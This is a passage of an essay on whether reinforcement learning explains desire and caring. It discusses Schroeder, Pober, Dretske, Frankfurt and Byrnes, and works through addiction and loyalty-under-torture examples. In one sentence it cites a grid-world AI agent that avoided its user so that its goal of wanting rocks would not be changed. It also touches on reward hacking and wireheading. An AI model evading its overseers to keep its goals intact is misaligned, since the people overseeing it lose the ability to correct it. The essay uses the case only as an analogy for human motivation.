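Suppose innate drives and ordinary learning together explain why a mother wants her daughter to be safe. A critic could accept this explanation but object that it covers only the mother's desire, because caring about a child takes more than wanting things for her. To judge this objection, we need to know what a desire is, and some philosophers think reinforcement learning explains that.

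### Desire as a setting of the reward system

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed such an answer in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). Metapsychology's review of the earlier book lists the three faces as motivation, pleasure and reward. Most philosophers had defined desire by motivation or pleasure, but Schroeder thought reward was more basic.

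*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) uses an example from Warren Quinn to illustrate the trouble with defining desire as motivation. A man turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. He doesn't seem to want the radios on, even though he is disposed to turn them on.

According to Arpaly and Schroeder, to desire something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward. They count anything that triggers reinforcement learning as a reward, whether or not the person worked for it. On their view, a desire that P is a lasting arrangement of the brain's reward system in which a representation of P helps produce the reward prediction error, the signal that drives learning. Pober compares the desire to a light bulb wired to a switch. The bulb stays wired when nobody presses the switch, and in the same way a sleeping mother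 can still want her daughter to be safe.

In one of Arpaly and Schroeder's examples, an inexperienced dancer called Juan steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, then he desired the smile or, more likely, something it stood for, such as his partner's approval. The signal makes the smile a reward, but he did not desire the signal itself, because his brain produced it in response to a representation of his partner. He could desire the signal only if a representation of it also triggered a positive learning signal. On this theory, people naturally desire things in the world, and desiring one's own reward signal is an unusual case.

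But the theory assumes that thoughts can be about things outside the head. When the daughter lies on the phone and says all is well, the mother's brain responds just as it would if this were true. Schroeder can say the mother wants her daughter to be safe, because that is what her thought is about, but his theory does not explain how the thought came to be about her daughter's safety rather than about reassuring phone calls.

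In lecture slides on what reward is, de Font Reaulx contrasts two answers. If reward is the signal, love and science become only means to activating it. If reward is the satisfaction of goals that a person has acquired, a parent's reward can be that her children flourish. Combining this second answer with Schroeder's theory would be circular, because reward would depend on desire and desire on reward. Schroeder avoids the circle by defining reward through learning.

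### Objections to the reward theory

A review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that his argument uses "reward" in two senses. In ordinary speech, a reward is something desirable that a person deserves or has worked for, and it changes her behaviour because she consciously expects more of the same. In learning theory, a reward is whatever reinforces behaviour. If the senses differ, a discovery about reinforcement need not apply to desire. The 2014 version of the argument is less exposed to this objection, because it looks for whatever in the brain causes the actions and feelings that people associate with desire, and claims that this is the reward system.

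That claim depends on disputed neuroscience. Schroeder places the reward system mainly in the dopamine circuits of the midbrain and the regions they connect to, but Pober notes that some researchers doubt whether these circuits compute reward at all. The rats that needed dopamine to learn about a mere change of flavour add to the problem, because if every event that triggers dopamine-driven learning is a reward, then an animal "desires" many things it is indifferent to. The theory needs a way to distinguish learning what is good from learning what comes next.

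Pober has a different complaint. He agrees that desires are states of the reward system, but thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong ones. They identify a desire with what the system treats as a reward on receipt, and he identifies it with what the system predicts will be rewarding. His example is Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, eats some to be polite and loves them. The two versions disagree about her and about drugs:

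| | Reward on receipt | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Marge, before she tastes frog legs | Already desires them | Does not desire them |
| Someone who would enjoy cocaine but expects nothing good from it | Already desires it | Does not desire it |
| A long-term addict whose brain predicts more reward than the drug brings | Desires it only as much as it rewards her | Desires it as much as she predicts |

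Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Marge always desired delicious food and didn't know that frog legs were delicious. This reply is harder to extend to cocaine, because it would imply that nearly everyone has an unnoticed desire for the drug. Pober's version fits better with Byrnes's view that what a person wants is their value function, which assigns a value even to a drug they haven't tried.

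How we define desire also affects whether an addict's craving counts as her own. Arpaly and Schroeder hold people responsible for what they do out of their intrinsic desires. They think addiction can reduce a person's responsibility because it exaggerates her predictions of reward without changing what she intrinsically desires. If the prediction is the desire, as Pober believes, this excuse no longer works.

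The theories also differ from Byrnes's account about what learning can change. Byrnes treats the reward function as an unlearned input to learning, so one particular daughter can be part of the value function but not the reward function. Schroeder's theory needs a system that can learn to treat her safety as a reward in its own right. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) explores whether social learning and conditioned reinforcement could shape the reward function in this way. In conditioned reinforcement, something becomes rewarding by accompanying other rewards.

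### Dretske on what reinforcement does

Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), tried to show how reinforcement could give a brain state its meaning as well as its effects. For example, a cat might learn to run to the kitchen when it hears a cupboard open. Some state in its brain occurs whenever the cupboard opens, but at first this state has no particular effect on running. Then the cat happens to run in as the cupboard opens and finds food, and reinforcement connects the state to running.

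Dretske distinguishes what triggers a movement from what explains why the trigger has that effect. When a cat runs at the sound of a cupboard opening, the sound triggers the run, but the cat's history of reinforcement explains why the sound leads to running rather than washing. Reinforcement connected the cat's internal state to running because that state indicated an open cupboard, so what the state is about helps explain what the cat does. On this account, a desire is a state that makes some outcome reinforcing. Hunger is a desire for food because it makes food reinforcing.

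Schroeder and Dretske both identify what an animal wants by asking what reinforces it. Schroeder looks at how the reward system is arranged now, while Dretske looks at how the animal's inner states acquired their functions. This gives Dretske a reason to disagree with the commenter who said that caring must come from evolution. A moth may dive when it hears a bat because moths that dived left more descendants. Dretske would say that the moth has no reason of its own to dive, because it did not learn to do so from experience. If so, a parent who protected her child only through an inherited reflex would not be acting on a desire for the child's safety, and caring would require individual learning.

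But Dretske's account does not settle what the cat wants. Each time it ran to the kitchen, there was food in the bowl, a taste in its mouth and a burst of activity in its brain, so its history is consistent with a desire for any of the three. Credit assignment may favour the food, for the reasons Byrnes gives, but neuroscientists would have to establish that, because Dretske's theory does not.

### Standing behind a desire

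Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, uses "care" in a very broad sense, in which minds care because they assess how things are going relative to their goals, from survival to getting a cup of coffee. Someone who wants coffee also values grinding the beans, though only the drinking is rewarding. An RL agent could clearly care in this way, so this kind of caring would not need a special mechanism.

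Harry Frankfurt thought that caring demanded more than desiring. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he compared drug addicts who crave their drug equally but differ in what they think of the craving. The unwilling addict wants to be rid of it, while the willing addict is glad of it and would try to restore it if it faded. A third, whom Frankfurt called a "wanton", has no view about which of his desires should move him. *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982) adds that caring has to last, whereas a desire can come and go in a moment. People who care about something are also vulnerable to what happens to it, and treat its losses as their own. In later work, Frankfurt said that people who care about something are committed to their desire for it, and will try to keep that desire alive if it weakens.

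Persistence does not seem to need anything beyond desire and planning. If the mother stopped loving her daughter, she would stop looking after her, so her present desire for her daughter's safety gives her a reason to protect her love. The grid-world agent behaved in the same way when it avoided its user so that it would go on wanting rocks.

This also explains why Byrnes's ice-cream eater wouldn't mind if his taste changed but would be appalled to stop loving his children. He wants chocolate only as long as he likes it. Derek Parfit called such desires conditional on their own persistence. But he wants his children to do well whether or not he will still want it later, so losing that desire would threaten something he wants now. The difference in content between the two desires explains his different reactions, without any extra layer beyond desire.

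Some parents may also value the love itself. Suppose a guardian would look after a daughter just as well if her mother stopped loving her. Many mothers would still not want to stop loving their daughters. Part of the reason may be that a daughter whose mother only appears to love her has lost something, even if she never finds out. If a mother refuses for her own sake as well, she has a desire about her desires. Byrnes can explain this by saying that people like to think of themselves as loving parents because others admire such parents.

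Identification is harder to explain by a single desire. A man might want his former business partner to go bankrupt, even if he would never hear about it. He then cares about the world in the sense defined at the start. But suppose he is also ashamed of the grudge and hopes to get over it. Frankfurt would say that he does not care about the bankruptcy in the full sense, because he does not identify with his desire for it.

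Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that Frankfurt's higher-order desires are only more desires. If a man has a grudge and wishes to be free of it, it is not obvious why the wish should count as what he really wants any more than the grudge does. Adding a further desire about the wish raises the same question. Frankfurt later answered that the series can stop when a person is satisfied with a desire, meaning that he has no inclination to change it. This is plausible, but it makes identifying with a desire a matter of having no conflict among desires, which a learner could reach without any new mechanism.

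Identification does require the ability to think about one's own desires. A rat that is short of salt presumably cannot do this, so it can't be ashamed of wanting the lever. A person's model of the world includes herself, and the idea of being spiteful can become unattractive to her through the same learning as any other idea. In a reply under *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes moral reflection in similar terms. On his account, people learn what is the case through observation and reasoning, but all their judgements about what ought to be come from their social and moral instincts.

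But reflection might not lead people to endorse caring. Another participant in that discussion found it fairly plausible that people will want to wirehead once they have reflected enough. The participant saw two reasons to refuse for now. People may yet discover a good reason not to do it, and those who wait may be able to do it better and for longer. Both reasons could eventually disappear. Byrnes found it hard to believe that reflection would lead him to accept a future without friendship or compassion. Neither offered evidence about what reflection does to people's desires. Still, the disagreement makes it risky to define caring as whatever survives reflection, since a mother may love her daughter without knowing what she would think after long reflection.

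### Medicines that block a reward

People who take medicines against their own cravings look like Frankfurt's unwilling addicts. Byrnes describes them as editing their reward function to agree with their value function. This describes naltrexone well, because it occupies the receptors that opioids act on. It fits disulfiram less well, because disulfiram stops the body from breaking down alcohol properly, so a drink causes flushing, nausea and a pounding headache. The drug changes what a drink does to the drinker without editing her reward function, which already treated nausea as bad.

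Choosing to take disulfiram, a medicine that makes people sick if they drink alcohol, does not require a desire about desires. Suppose that in the morning a woman values a sober evening at 3 and an evening of drinking at −2, but knows that by eight o'clock a drink will seem worth 5. Without the medicine, she will drink. If the expected sickness lowers the drink's value by 8, to −3, she will stay sober. To choose the tablet, she needs only a desire to be sober and an accurate forecast of what she will do. She can plan around the craving without any opinion about whether it is truly hers.

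Naltrexone can also change what the person wants. If an opioid addict values a dose at 5 and the medicine reduces its reward to nothing, each blocked dose produces a negative prediction error. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value falls to 4, then 3.2, then 2.56. Real cravings are unlikely to fade this smoothly, because stress and reminders can bring them back. Still, the example shows how someone can use ordinary learning to get rid of a desire if she has another desire that favours doing so.

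A harder test would remove the practical benefits. Suppose a recovering alcoholic is spending the winter at a research station where there is nothing to drink. One pill would remove his craving, and another would leave the craving but make it painless. With either pill, he will stay sober and feel equally well. If he prefers to lose the craving, he has a desire about his desires that does not depend on comfort or sobriety. Frankfurt's theory predicts that some people would have this preference. Byrnes could accept it too, because the thought of being a man who longs for drink may be unpleasant in itself. The preference would show that people have desires about desires, but not that such desires come from a separate system.

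### The prisoner who would not talk

Loyalty under torture seems to be better evidence of a separate system, because the reward for giving in is immediate and enormous. Wei Dai probably raised the case of the captured revolutionary. A later comment in the exchange refers to *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* as its writer's own work, and *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision theory* attributes that essay to Dai.

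The participant compared revealing the secret to reward hacking, because it would stop the revolutionary's pain but defeat his purpose. The participant took the revolutionary's refusal as evidence that people have an inborn utility maximiser whose scores for states of the world can become fixed. On this view, people learn these scores from social pressure, other rewards and reasoning. The participant also suggested that evolution had adjusted the brain's connections and learning rules to prevent the kinds of reward hacking that most harmed our ancestors. The result would probably be a jumble of partial solutions that would be of limited help to AI designers.

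*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* draws a similar contrast between RL agents, whose only goal is to maximise expected reward, and a future AI with a utility function over states of affairs. The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because an RL agent that scores the future with its present reward function also values states of the world. Scoring such states is therefore not in itself a departure from RL, and the lock is the more distinctive part of the proposal.

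*Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on the evolution of human motives, gives a reason to doubt that evolution built a new maximiser. When our ancestors began to reason about consequences, they used this ability to get rewards they already wanted, such as food, sex and allies. This was a much simpler change than building a new system to maximise descendants. But a lock on certain goals could be simpler still, because in the temporal-difference rule a value stops changing if its learning rate falls to zero. The brain might need only a way to lower that rate for those goals.

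Byrnes replied that the prisoner simply weighs the pain against his wish to be admired, an explanation that doesn't require a mechanism for locking values in place. Byrnes also thought evolution could have dealt with reward hacking among our ancestors by editing the reward function, without changing the learning rules.

This reply can explain whatever a single prisoner does, because we can say that admiration outweighed pain if he dies in silence and the reverse if he talks. The hedonist could likewise explain the experiments on helping by adding another feeling whenever an observer chose to suffer. To test the reply, Byrnes would have to measure the strength of each reward independently of the prisoner's choice, and then predict who will hold out.

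Byrnes's theory of social drives does lead to some predictions. He thinks that admiration is most rewarding when it comes from people who feel important to us, and that it loses force when we can take it for granted. A prisoner should therefore hold out better for comrades whose respect he could lose than for a devoted friend who would forgive him anything. More awkwardly, the theory also suggests that the prisoner might seek his torturer's approval, since threats and pain are among the things that make someone feel important to us. Byrnes can answer that the brain treats enemies differently, but then he needs to say in advance when it will class someone as an enemy.

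The two explanations differ more clearly over repeated sessions. Say that the prisoner at first values silence at 10 and talking at 0, that each session brings pain worth −5, and that his learning rate is 0.2:

| | Total reward per session of silence | What happens to the value of silence |
|---|---|---|
| No social reward | −5 | Falls below 0 after five sessions, so he talks |
| Imagined admiration worth 6 | 1 | Falls towards 1, so he stays silent |
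| Locked value | −5 | Stays at 10, so he stays silent |

A prisoner who keeps silent because he expects admiration and one whose loyalty has locked should respond differently to learning that their comrades already believe they have talked. If Byrnes is right, this news should weaken the prisoner's resolve, either at once or over the following sessions, whereas it should make no difference if his loyalty has locked. Byrnes could reply that the prisoner imagines the approval of people who would have admired him if they had known he kept silent. That is reasonable, since people do feel ashamed of things nobody will discover, but if Byrnes can say this after every failed prediction, no behaviour could refute him.

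The claim that goals lock is no easier to refute, because the participant said only that it happens sometimes. A defender would have to say which goals lock and when, and then show that later rewards do not shift them. Frankfurt described people who find that they cannot bring themselves to betray what they love. The prisoner might say the same of himself, but a man whose loyalty was very strong without being locked would probably say it too.

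Researchers could test this by asking volunteers to keep a promise while holding a hand in painfully cold water, repeating the test over several weeks, and varying whether anyone would ever learn who had kept the promise. They would first have to measure separately how much each volunteer minds the cold and values approval. If people who cared little for approval and had nothing else to gain kept their promises every week with no sign of weakening, that would count strongly against Byrnes's explanation.
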